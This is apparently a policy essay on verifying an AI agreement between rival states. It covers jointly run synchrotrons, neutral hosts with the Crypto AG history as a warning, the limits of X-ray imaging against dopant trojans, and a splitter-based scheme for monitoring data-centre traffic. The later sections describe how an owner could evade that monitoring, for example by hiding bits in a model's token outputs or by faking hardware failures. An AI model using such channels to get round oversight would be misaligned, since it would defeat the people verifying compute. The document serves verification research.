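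Russia joined the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble on 23 June 2014 (ESRF 2014), only three months after it annexed Crimea. Its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had a much greater effect. In a statement dated 29 March, the facility's council suspended new collaborations with Russian institutes, invitations to Russian organisations to join advisory bodies, and participation in Russian events. Russia declined to attend the meeting, according to ESRF (2022).

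The council did not end Russia's membership. Science|Business reported that in mid-2022 Russia was still a member, contributing 6 percent of the budget, but that collaboration was on hold in practice. A state can therefore keep its legal share of a synchrotron while losing much of its practical role.

CERN went further, although Russia had only been an observer there. On 8 March 2022 its council suspended that status and new collaborations with Russia. Later that month, according to CERN, it stopped granting associate positions to new people from Russian and Belarusian institutions. The Associated Press reported that nearly 7 percent of CERN's more than 18,000 researchers had links to Russian institutions, so cutting ties at once would have removed over 1,200 people.

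Existing work continued until the cooperation agreements expired. IET's *CERN will cease collaboration with Russia and Belarus from 2024* reports that CERN's council announced in 2022 that it intended to let them expire, but could reconsider if the situation in Ukraine changed. The agreement with Belarus ended in June 2024, and cooperation with Russian institutes ended on 30 November. Some Russian scientists could stay under other arrangements, according to Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes*.

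Both laboratories kept running, but that is weak evidence that a facility shared by only two rivals would. The laboratories' remaining members agreed with each other about Russia and could pay for the work without it. According to a CERN Council resolution, CERN's members also waived Ukraine's contributions and covered the shortfall themselves. If China left a beamline that it shared only with the United States, the facility would lose half its staff and perhaps half its money, and there would be no other member to make up the loss. Even if the remaining equipment still worked perfectly, China would have no reason to believe the images.

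### The case for joint operation and the objections to it

Joint operation lets both states watch a scan from start to finish, which duplicate laboratories cannot do. Neither state is alone with the equipment after the last check, so neither can easily tamper with it unnoticed. Both see the same chip go on the stage, which rules out many innocent explanations for conflicting images. A record signed by both states would also be more persuasive to other governments than an image from one state alone.

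The cost depends mainly on whether the states build a new ring. A treaty synchrotron as good as Argonne's would probably cost more than the upgrade there did, while NIST's beamlines at Brookhaven cost about $17 million each on average. Participants in a 2011 British-Norwegian workshop worried that a dedicated facility for warhead inspections might be too expensive. For chips, a joint beamline in an existing laboratory looks like a better use of money, since sharing the ring as well would add little protection.

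A beamline would also be quicker to build than a ring, but negotiating its rules could take years. SESAME took more than two decades, long enough for many generations of AI chips to be replaced. The two states could begin with observers and a harmless chip whose design is published, while their engineers develop the sealed equipment. They would need to agree on basic terms early, because ambiguous ones caused so much trouble in the 2010 exercise.

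Either state could walk out, perhaps just before a scan that would expose it. No design can prevent this, but the states can make leaving less useful. If the agreement treats a missed session as a violation, the state that leaves will at least have to explain itself. Each state should also hold hashes of earlier scans and, where the owner allows it, the raw data, so that past results remain usable. The facility has to survive ordinary diplomatic crises, though it does not have to outlive the AI agreement it serves, and SESAME's record of surviving such crises is encouraging.

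Insiders are harder to deal with. A joint beamline gives foreign engineers a legitimate reason to spend months beside sensitive equipment, and an intelligence service would certainly be interested in them. Pairing staff from the two sides helps only if both understand what they are watching. Norway and the United Kingdom noticed that hosts and inspectors became friendlier during their week-long exercise in 2009, which built trust but could also weaken their professional detachment. Rotating staff would limit this, though new arrivals would know the equipment less well. The states could also test the staff by planting a harmless breach, such as a seal that does not match its photograph.

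Legal restrictions might block a jointly operated facility. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it to that person's country, even inside the United States. Synchrotrons can host many foreign scientists partly because the rules exempt basic research intended for publication, but secret images of a chip would not qualify. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022, so a joint team might need US licenses to discuss an American AI accelerator. The Department of Energy, which owns Argonne, also has security rules for foreign visitors. China has its own controls on exporting technology and important data.

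Governments that signed an AI agreement could write exemptions for inspections into their laws. There is some precedent for protecting a single project from a wider dispute. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* reports that Russia has remained in ITER, the international fusion reactor in France. An exemption for chip inspections would be harder to win, because it would release the very technology that the export controls were meant to protect. The engineers could postpone that problem by developing the beamline with older chips and parts that are not export-controlled, much as Britain and Norway used cobalt in place of plutonium. They would still need the exemption before a Chinese inspector could examine a leading American accelerator.

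## Facilities in a neutral country

A neutral country could host the scans, so that neither the United States nor China would control the building and engineers from both could work there on equal terms. American licensing rules would still apply to an AI chip flown to Zurich, for example. No published proposal appears to name a host for chip inspections, so any assessment of possible hosts is inference.

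"Neutral" can mean at least four things, and a country can be neutral in one sense but not in the others:

- A non-aligned country belongs to no military alliance.
- A disinterested country gains nothing from either a pass or a failure.
- A country is out of reach if neither rival can punish it badly for an unwelcome result.
- A technically independent laboratory gets its equipment, software and expertise from neither rival.

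International law deals mainly with neutrality in wartime. The Hague conventions of 1907, for example, forbid armies to march through a neutral state but contain no rules for testing chips in peacetime. A country's alliances are the easiest thing to check, but an inspector would care more about who built the laboratory's detector and whether the laboratory could report a trojan without fear of retaliation.

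### Who paid for the Swiss chip images

Switzerland is the obvious candidate because the leading X-ray images of chips come from there. The Paul Scherrer Institute, which developed the fast detector itself, has 2,300 employees and an annual budget of about 450 million Swiss francs. It belongs to the ETH Domain, a group of federal universities and research institutes. The known funders of the work behind the 4-nanometre images are Swiss and European. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded the project, which began in 2021, and ETH Zurich's record of the resulting paper, *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2024), also lists a European Union grant.

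Americans have been involved from the start. Levi, a semiconductor specialist in California, and Aeppli, an X-ray physicist in Switzerland, trace the idea to their conversations about how to check a chip. *Chip Scan* (Levi, 2020), a set of slides for an American conference on government microelectronics, lists the partners as the University of Southern California (USC), the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, and the Swiss institutes. According to one slide, the most advanced chipmaking is about 60 times closer to mainland China than to the United States, presumably because it is in Taiwan.

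Some US government money may also have gone into the work. *Chip Scan*, a paper by the Swiss and American team (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues), carries a notice that the US government may reprint it for official purposes regardless of copyright. American agencies often require such a notice on research they fund, but the paper names no agency. IARPA's RAVEN programme was funding another group at USC to image a square centimetre of chip within 25 days, according to USC Viterbi's *In the News* (2017). American intelligence was therefore paying for the same kind of imaging at the same university, but this does not show that IARPA paid for any of the Swiss experiments.

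None of this suggests that anyone in Washington influenced the images, but a Chinese inspector would worry more about how well American engineers know the microscope. According to Levi, the 2018 version of the laminography microscope is now at Argonne, so American engineers can study its weaknesses whenever they like. Levi was still a co-author when Aidukas and colleagues described faster ways to scan chips in 2025. No Chinese or Russian institution appears among the partners. The Swiss could partly correct this imbalance by giving Chinese engineers an identical microscope and time to take it apart.

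The microscope itself also depends on American suppliers. *LamNI* (Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues, 2020) lists two: Zygo, which makes the laser and electronics that measure the sample's position, and nPoint, which makes the fine scanning stage. The larger stages come from Steinmeyer in Dresden. An inspector from Beijing would want to check the position readings separately. The designers made a similar check by using software to re-estimate the positions from the X-ray patterns, and the results differed from the laser readings by only about 4 nanometres.

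### Swiss sanctions and American tariffs

Switzerland belongs to no military alliance, but it does take sides on sanctions. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Swiss government only tried to stop companies from using Switzerland to get around EU sanctions. On 28 February 2022, four days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it adopted the EU's sanctions, and it has since adopted most of the later rounds. But it refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine.

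Russia put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly states in March 2022. That August it turned down a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying that Switzerland was no longer neutral. Russian inspectors could therefore expect their government to object to any Swiss result. Swiss sanctions also restrict technical services to Russia, so the laboratory might need an exemption before working with Russian officials.

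China has less reason to object. Switzerland did not adopt the EU's 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang, and American and Chinese officials chose Geneva for their first government talks on AI, in May 2024. American pressure on Switzerland is the greater concern for an agreement between the United States and China. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods. It agreed to lower the rate to 15 percent that November, after Swiss companies promised large investments in America. The dispute, though unrelated to chip inspections, showed how much Washington could hurt a small exporting country.

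### Crypto AG

Switzerland's neutral image has also served as cover for espionage. Crypto AG, a company in the canton of Zug, made cipher machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. In 1951 its founder, the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, met William Friedman, a codebreaker acting for American intelligence. According to the National Security Archive (2020), the meeting reportedly laid the basis for a "gentlemen's understanding" on control of the machines. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company together.

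From then on the two services rigged machines so they could read the messages, and more than 120 countries bought Crypto equipment, according to DW. The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993, but the Americans stayed. Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair* reports that the company went into liquidation in 2018.

Most of what outsiders know about the Swiss side comes from *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services. In 1977, Crypto AG's former head of research told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had ordered the weaknesses in its machines. Army signals specialists advised obtaining a suspect machine from abroad. They got one from a neighbouring country in 1982 and concluded a year later that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering,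 though they noticed that the circuit did not match the user documentation.

The police investigated the company again in 1994, after Iran had jailed a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, for nine months on suspicion of spying. They questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company, but only two could describe any manipulation. They traced its ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, but it told the police it had no sign of this.

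The service wanted to break the weak ciphers itself, and later got the technical details with American consent. At any one time, only its chief and one or two others knew about the arrangement. The GPDel found no evidence that any defence minister learned of it before 2019.

German and Swiss broadcasters and the Washington Post (Miller 2020, *The intelligence coup of the century*) made the story public in February 2020. The GPDel opened its inquiry two days later and heard 32 current and former officials. It concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did, because their intelligence service and the Americans had acted by mutual agreement. It also found that Swiss law still allowed Swiss intelligence and a foreign service to jointly use a company in Switzerland to spy on other countries.

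The most worrying part for a neutral laboratory is that Swiss ministers could have vouched for the company in good faith and been wrong. For the same reason, a minister's assurance that nobody had compromised a beamline would be weak evidence. The GPDel also warned that foreign services may seek out Swiss companies because other countries trust them. A laboratory that judged chips for rival powers would be an even more attractive target.

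Crypto AG was a private company with hidden owners that sold sealed machines to customers who mostly could not check them. The Soviet Union and China were suspicious of the company and never became customers. A public institute that publishes its methods and has inspectors from both rivals in the room would be much harder to corrupt unnoticed, so the Crypto AG case does not show that a neutral laboratory must fail.

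The Swiss government used Crypto machines too, and the GPDel found that it never received weak ones. The GPDel attributed this partly to the authorities' ability to examine the machines and influence their design. But another Swiss manufacturer sold the government insecure equipment. Swiss television later identified the company as Omnisec, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). Swiss ownership was therefore not enough to protect even Swiss customers, who needed to be able to test what they bought.

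### Other possible hosts

The table applies the same criteria to Switzerland and four other countries. Its last column covers both the X-ray source and the laboratory's technical independence.

| Host | Alliances | Stake in the result | Exposure to pressure | X-ray source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | None | Applies EU sanctions to Russia; needs foreign AI chips | US tariffs | Proven on chips, with American partners |
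| Sweden | NATO since March 2024 | An ally's security | Relies on the US for defence | Suitable, with Western partners |
| Brazil | 1947 defence pact that includes the US | Belongs to BRICS with China and Russia | US tariffs; China is its largest customer | Bright ring, no comparable record with chips |
| Singapore | None, but hosts US Navy ships | Has large chip factories | Trades heavily with both | Ring too small |
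| Austria | None | Applies EU sanctions to Russia | Some protection from EU membership | None |

Sweden has the best equipment after Switzerland. The *NanoMAX example dataset* contains ptychography scans from the MAX IV laboratory in Lund at 13 X-ray energies, from 5 to 17 kiloelectronvolts. That range includes the energy the Swiss group used when it first imaged the Pentium chip. But Sweden is a NATO member, so Chinese or Russian inspectors would be unlikely to accept it as a judge between their country and the United States.

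Sweden's earlier position outside NATO was not a reliable guide to its neutrality either. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG*, Swedish intelligence was part of a secret group called Maximator from 1976, along with Denmark, West Germany, the Netherlands and France. The members shared details of Crypto AG's weakened ciphers to read other countries' diplomatic messages.

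Brazil is more promising than its formal alliance suggests, because it has close relations with China and its Sirius synchrotron, near Campinas, is one of the few very bright new rings outside the rivals and their closest allies. Sirius has an emittance of about 0.25 nanometre-radians, so roughly 6 percent of its beam is coherent in the horizontal direction at a wavelength of 0.2 nanometres, compared with about 0.3 percent at the old Swiss ring. Sirius already has stations for ptychography, but its staff would need time to match the Swiss group's experience. The website of CNPEM, the centre that runs Sirius, has the abstract of a talk in which Holler (2026) describes the new Swiss optics and a fast shutter for the more powerful beam. If Brazil copied the Swiss instrument, it would also copy any flaw in it.

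Singapore's small ring produces too few coherent X-rays at the energies needed to penetrate a chip. Austria has no synchrotron X-ray source. Either country could host the negotiations, store sealed chips or run the computers, but the scans would have to take place elsewhere.

A host may not need a complete imaging laboratory. Holler and colleagues brought the one-tonne Swiss laminography microscope to the beamline fully assembled and lifted it into place with two cranes. They had designed its connections so that staff could plug it in within minutes. The rivals could therefore build and seal a microscope together, then take it to any suitable synchrotron. The host would provide the beam, the building and the guards, so its lack of technical independence would matter much less. Specialists would still have to align the instrument with the beam, and both sides would have to watch them.

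### An international owner

An international organisation could own the microscope instead. The nearest example is the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, south-east of Vienna, which analyse nuclear samples and supply samples to the agency's network of outside laboratories. Austria hosts the laboratories but does not run them. Under the IAEA's agreements on privileges and immunities, Austrian officials may not enter its premises without permission, and no government may search or seize its property and archives. The staff promise not to take instructions from any government.

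Having an international organisation own the instrument and the data would solve some problems that a neutral state cannot. A Swiss court could order the Paul Scherrer Institute to hand over images, and a Swiss minister could close the beamline, but neither would be lawful under international ownership. China and the United States would also both have a say in choosing the organisation's director and approving its budget, whereas they have no say in how Switzerland runs its laboratories.

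Immunity does not keep out spies, however. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Immunity also does not guarantee that a state will accept the results. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, accusing the agency of helping to justify the Israeli and American attacks the month before.

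The IAEA has no synchrotron of its own, but it shares an X-ray station at the Elettra synchrotron in Trieste, Italy, for research and training. A new organisation could similarly rent a beamline in Switzerland or Brazil, install a jointly built microscope there, and have the host declare the room inviolable. The host could still cut off the beam, but this would only delay a scan.

### The case for a neutral host, premise by premise

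1. *The rivals need someone else to settle a disagreement.* They might not if they can exchange chips and raw data, which would expose most honest mistakes. If one of them is lying, it may reject a neutral verdict as well.
2. *A neutral host does not care who wins.* It probably cares about buying AI chips. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on Switzerland's purchases of advanced ones, though not on Sweden's. It dropped the plan in May, but a host could reasonably fear a repeat.
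3. *The host can resist pressure.* When the United States announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods in July 2025, President Trump openly linked it to the prosecution of Brazil's former president, Jair Bolsonaro. A government willing to do that over a trial might do the same over an accusation that it had hidden a trojan.
4. *The host's government can vouch for its laboratory.* The Crypto AG case is strong evidence against this, because the intelligence service kept its own ministers in the dark.
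5. *A third laboratory will not repeat the rivals' mistakes.* It will repeat some if it buys the same detectors or runs the same software. SDSC, the Swiss Data Science Center, is developing reconstruction methods for the Paul Scherrer Institute that use generative models. They would be independent of Argonne's code but might also erase an unfamiliar circuit.
6. *Other countries will believe the result.* Many probably would, but the losing side can always find a reason to call the host biased, as Russia did in 2022.

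The weakest premise is that the host government's word can be trusted, but an inspection doesn't have to depend on it if both rivals can examine the equipment. Pressure on the host is harder to deal with. The agreement could require the instrument to send hashes of the data to several capitals during the scan. This would prevent the host from secretly changing its findings afterwards, but it could still refuse to do the next scan.

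### What a neutral host adds to imaging at home

A neutral laboratory would be of little use to an inspector that can scan the chip in its own country, since the inspector will trust its own engineers more. It would be more useful to the accused owner and to governments that have to decide which rival to believe.

Suppose Argonne finds a trojan in a Chinese chip, Huairou finds none, and an outside government thinks each equally likely to be right. A neutral laboratory then scans the disputed patch. If it is honest, it detects a real trojan 90 percent of the time and wrongly reports one 5 percent of the time. But there is a chance *c* that it secretly works for Washington and will report a trojan whatever it sees. If it does report one, the probability that the trojan is real is

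$$P = \frac{c+0.9(1-c)}{\big[c+0.9(1-c)\big]+\big[c+0.05(1-c)\big]}$$

This gives 95 percent for a laboratory that is certainly honest, 86 percent if *c* is 10 percent, and 74 percent if *c* is 30 percent. The inputs are illustrative, but the result shows how quickly suspicion reduces the value of a neutral laboratory's verdict.

If the laboratory clears the chip instead, the probability of a trojan falls to about 10 percent, whatever the value of *c*, because a laboratory working for Washington would not have cleared it. A Swiss laboratory with American partners would therefore be most persuasive when it cleared a Chinese chip. A Brazilian laboratory with Chinese ties would be most persuasive when it confirmed an American report of a trojan. If the rivals can't agree on one neutral host, they could send the disputed chip to two hosts likely to be biased in opposite directions.

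## The case for not needing chips that both sides trust

Neutral hosts, duplicate laboratories and joint beamlines are all ways to convince two states that the same chip is clean. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya recommends largely giving up on that goal. Cankaya calls mutual trust in chips "borderline impossible" between rival nations and proposes that each state rely only on its own chips to verify an AI agreement. If this worked, neither state would have to believe the other's X-ray images of a verification chip.

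### Thirty years of information barriers

The historical evidence comes from nuclear arms control. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the information barriers that researchers have built since the late 1980s and finds that none has won wide acceptance. No system has satisfied both the owner and the inspector. Most designers wanted simple equipment, but few achieved it. One American system ran Windows XP, and Kütt and Glaser's own first attempt ran Linux on a board with proprietary parts.

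Kütt and Glaser still sought hardware that both sides could trust. They built their next barrier around the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with only about 4,200 transistors, inside an Apple IIe computer. It is implausible that the chip's designers planned to defeat a warhead inspection decades later, and enthusiasts have since worked out its entire circuit from photographs. The prototype could detect subtle differences in radiation within two to three minutes. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* describes a 2026 design that goes further by replacing digital electronics with about 500 resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors, each about a centimetre in size.

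Rivals might therefore come to trust a very simple device, although no treaty has used either of these. Cankaya allows for this, writing that arms control researchers failed at anything beyond "extremely minimal" custom chips. In an earlier blog post, *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya wrote that they failed, without making that exception. But the 6502 in the prototype runs at one megahertz, and a typical network link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion bits a second.

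### The difficulty of proving an absence

Testing can reveal a trojan in a chip, but it can rarely rule one out. Suppose a trojan activates only in response to one particular 64-bit number. An inspector who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

Cankaya quotes "one review" as saying there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. The quotation appears to come from *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), which is a research paper, not a review. Kemp and colleagues were proposing a way to protect warhead secrets without electronics or software, so they had a reason to stress the weakness of electronics. Their remark is also ten years old, and the lack of an accepted method does not mean nobody could develop one.

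*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a newer survey, is better evidence. It assesses existing defences from chip design through manufacturing and finds that no single technique protects a chip well enough. However, it recommends combining several layers of defence, whereas Cankaya would put the effort elsewhere.

### Changing dopants without changing the layout

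Some of the trojans that Huang describes change only a transistor's dopants, which are impurities such as boron or phosphorus. This can leave the transistor permanently on or off without altering its outline or the wiring. In a verification chip, such a change might disable a check or make a random number generator predictable. Cankaya describes these trojans as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, citing a news article about the research. Arms control specialists Philippe and d'Errico (2020) raise a similar concern in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, warning that someone could manipulate hardware below the level of the transistor.

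The claim about electron microscopes may be too strong. Once technicians have stripped away the layers above, regions with different dopants can charge differently under the electron beam and look lighter or darker. Baker and colleagues also cite research suggesting that delayering could reveal analog trojans. But an analog trojan can include an extra component, so a method that finds one might still miss a change in dopants alone.

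X-ray ptychography is less suited to the task. At the energies used for chips, it mainly measures how densely electrons are packed, which dopants barely change. There appears to be no published attempt to find a dopant trojan this way, but a rough estimate shows the difficulty. Heavily doped silicon contains about 10²⁰ dopant atoms per cubic centimetre, or one for every 500 silicon atoms. A boron atom has 5 electrons and a phosphorus atom has 15, so replacing one with the other changes the electron density by

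$$(15-5)\times 10^{20} = 10^{21}\ \text{electrons per cm}^3$$

A copper wire and the glass-like insulation around it differ by about 1.8 × 10²⁴ electrons per cubic centimetre, which is 1,800 times the difference that boron dopants make in silicon. Because photons arrive at random, a feature with a tenth of the contrast needs a hundred times the exposure. Seeing the boron as clearly as a copper wire of the same size would therefore take about three million times the exposure, which would damage the chip long before the scan finished. Arsenic, with 33 electrons, would show up better but would still be hundreds of times fainter than copper. A synchrotron might also detect arsenic from the characteristic X-rays it emits, but boron's are so weak that the chip would absorb them.

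The published X-ray method can show an added wire, contact or transistor, but not which dopant a transistor contains. Even a facility that both sides fully trusted would miss a trojan made only by changing dopants.

Reviewing the design would close part of the gap. A complete layout file specifies where the factory should put the dopants, so an inspector with the file could look for suspicious choices by the designer. The inspector would still not detect a factory secretly departing from the file.

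### Optical splitters and paired checking

Cankaya's alternative starts at the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The owner is the state that runs the data centre, and the inspector wants to know what the owner's computers have been doing, without necessarily seeing the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the first five of the alternative's six steps, and Cankaya's working paper adds the sixth.

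1. Cleaning. Every packet of data passes through equipment that overwrites any technical fields in which the owner could hide a message. Some of these fields have to be unpredictable for security reasons. Each side's own chip therefore commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the equipment uses a combination of the two. It also sends the packets out on a fixed schedule, which limits the messages that the owner could hide in their timing.
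2. Hashing. The inspector's chip calculates hashes of the contents and sends only these out of the building, along an optical fibre.
3. Splitting. A passive splitter gives the owner a copy of the same light signal. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together. It contains no transistors or software, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope.
4. Checking. The owner's chip calculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If the inspector's chip has sent anything extra, the two will not match.
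5. Resending. The inspector's chip could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light. The owner's equipment therefore converts the signal to electricity and sends it out again as fresh light. Another splitter lets the inspector's chip confirm that the hashes are unchanged.
6. Auditing. The inspector later picks some hashes at random. The owner supplies the matching data to a sealed room in the data centre, where each side's computers repeat the calculations and check them against the agreement. The room releases a verdict only if the computers agree.

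Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each side can check what those chips send. In the sealed room, the inspector can even use an accelerator it does not trust. The inspector's own simple chip gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the answer the owner claims, so a rigged accelerator could match that answer only by doing the calculation.

Splitters could also give both states identical raw data from an X-ray detector, though this is an inference, and it would solve less of the problem than splitters do in the data centre. A splitter copies whatever the detector sends, including a false pattern. In the data centre, each side can check a result by repeating the calculation from the same inputs, but nobody can recreate the exact X-rays that reached the detector. To check the pattern, the states would have to scan the chip again with equipment they had some other reason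 to trust.

### Where the design stands in 2026

When Cankaya and colleagues published the design in June 2026, they had built no hardware and had tested it only in a Python simulation, at about 39 million bits a second. They expected a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Most of the parts already exist, and other researchers have cleaned packets at 100 billion bits a second with a reprogrammed network switch. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes another design in which neither side has to trust the other's hardware, so the idea does not depend on one team.

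The largest leak that Cankaya and colleagues identify is in the AI system's own answers. Rounding differences between runs mean that a repeated calculation may not produce exactly the same text. An owner could exploit the allowed variation to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this gives

$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 40\ \text{million bits per second}$$

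That is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte AI model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the owner controls every answer. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would largely close the leak, and recent work suggests this is feasible. Faking hardware failures would let the owner send only about 1,000 bits a day.

The device also doesn't stop a forbidden calculation inside the data centre, but only makes it harder to get the results out. Guards and sensors would have to rule out hidden radios and signals sent through the power lines. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the working paper's version on the forum LessWrong, objected that states would still need to trust a system for tracking chips, because a government could build a data centre without the inspector knowing. Cankaya agreed that this was important but treated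 it as a separate problem.

Each state still needs chips that it can trust. Cankaya would distrust any chip that a state had not made and assembled at home, but acknowledges that securing even one country's supply takes years. Few states could follow this rule for fast chips. A state that buys from a foreign factory could scan a sample at its own synchrotron, and would not need its rival to believe the images. This would be easier than a shared inspection, although the problem with dopants would remain.

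### Where chip inspection remains useful

Inspection matters most if the states want to use verification features built into the accelerators. Baker and colleagues think these features could give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, because they can record activity that never reaches an outside cable, but also consider them hard to secure. Splitters around a data centre cannot show that such a feature works as claimed, so the inspector would need other evidence about the chip. For separate monitoring devices, Baker and colleagues suggest that both states could agree on a simple, open-source design and examine it together. X-ray imaging could then help confirm that a factory had followed the design.

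A check that misses some trojans can still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough compared with the reward. Cankaya borrows this reasoning from cryptographic work on adversaries who want to stay hidden, and uses it to justify layers of imperfect monitoring. The same reasoning supports imperfect chip inspections. If X-rays would probably expose any added circuitry, an adversary would have to work with the transistors already in the design. That should make it much harder to add a hidden transmitter or a circuit that recognises a secret signal. X-ray inspection would not deter a state that could achieve its aim by changing dopants, so the inspector would also need to test how the chip behaves.

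*COVERT* (2026) describes such a test for microprocessors bought on the open market. The test looks for trojans by triggering rare events inside the processor, and it does not need a trusted copy of the chip for comparison. In principle, it could reveal a dopant trojan that changed the processor's behaviour, but not one whose trigger the test never produced.

For equipment that the inspector controls, Baker and colleagues also suggest running the same calculation on devices from several suppliers. If a backdoor in one device activates and changes the answer, that answer will differ from the others. This could work even if the backdoor was invisible to X-rays. With only two devices, the inspector would know something was wrong but not which device was at fault. Cankaya's sealed room would therefore have at least three sets of computers, including one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector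 and one by a third party.

The comparison fails if the suppliers coordinate their backdoors or unknowingly use the same compromised component. It would also miss a backdoor that leaked secrets without changing any answers, and it cannot directly check random number generators, since even uncompromised ones should produce different outputs.

There is little practical evidence on how well this works with truly different hardware. Cankaya cites SAFER PATH, a system meant to compare different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical ones on a single chip. AI calculations are harder to compare because even devices that work correctly may round numbers differently. The Verde system produced identical results on several models of accelerator by fixing the order of the arithmetic, but Nvidia designed all of them.
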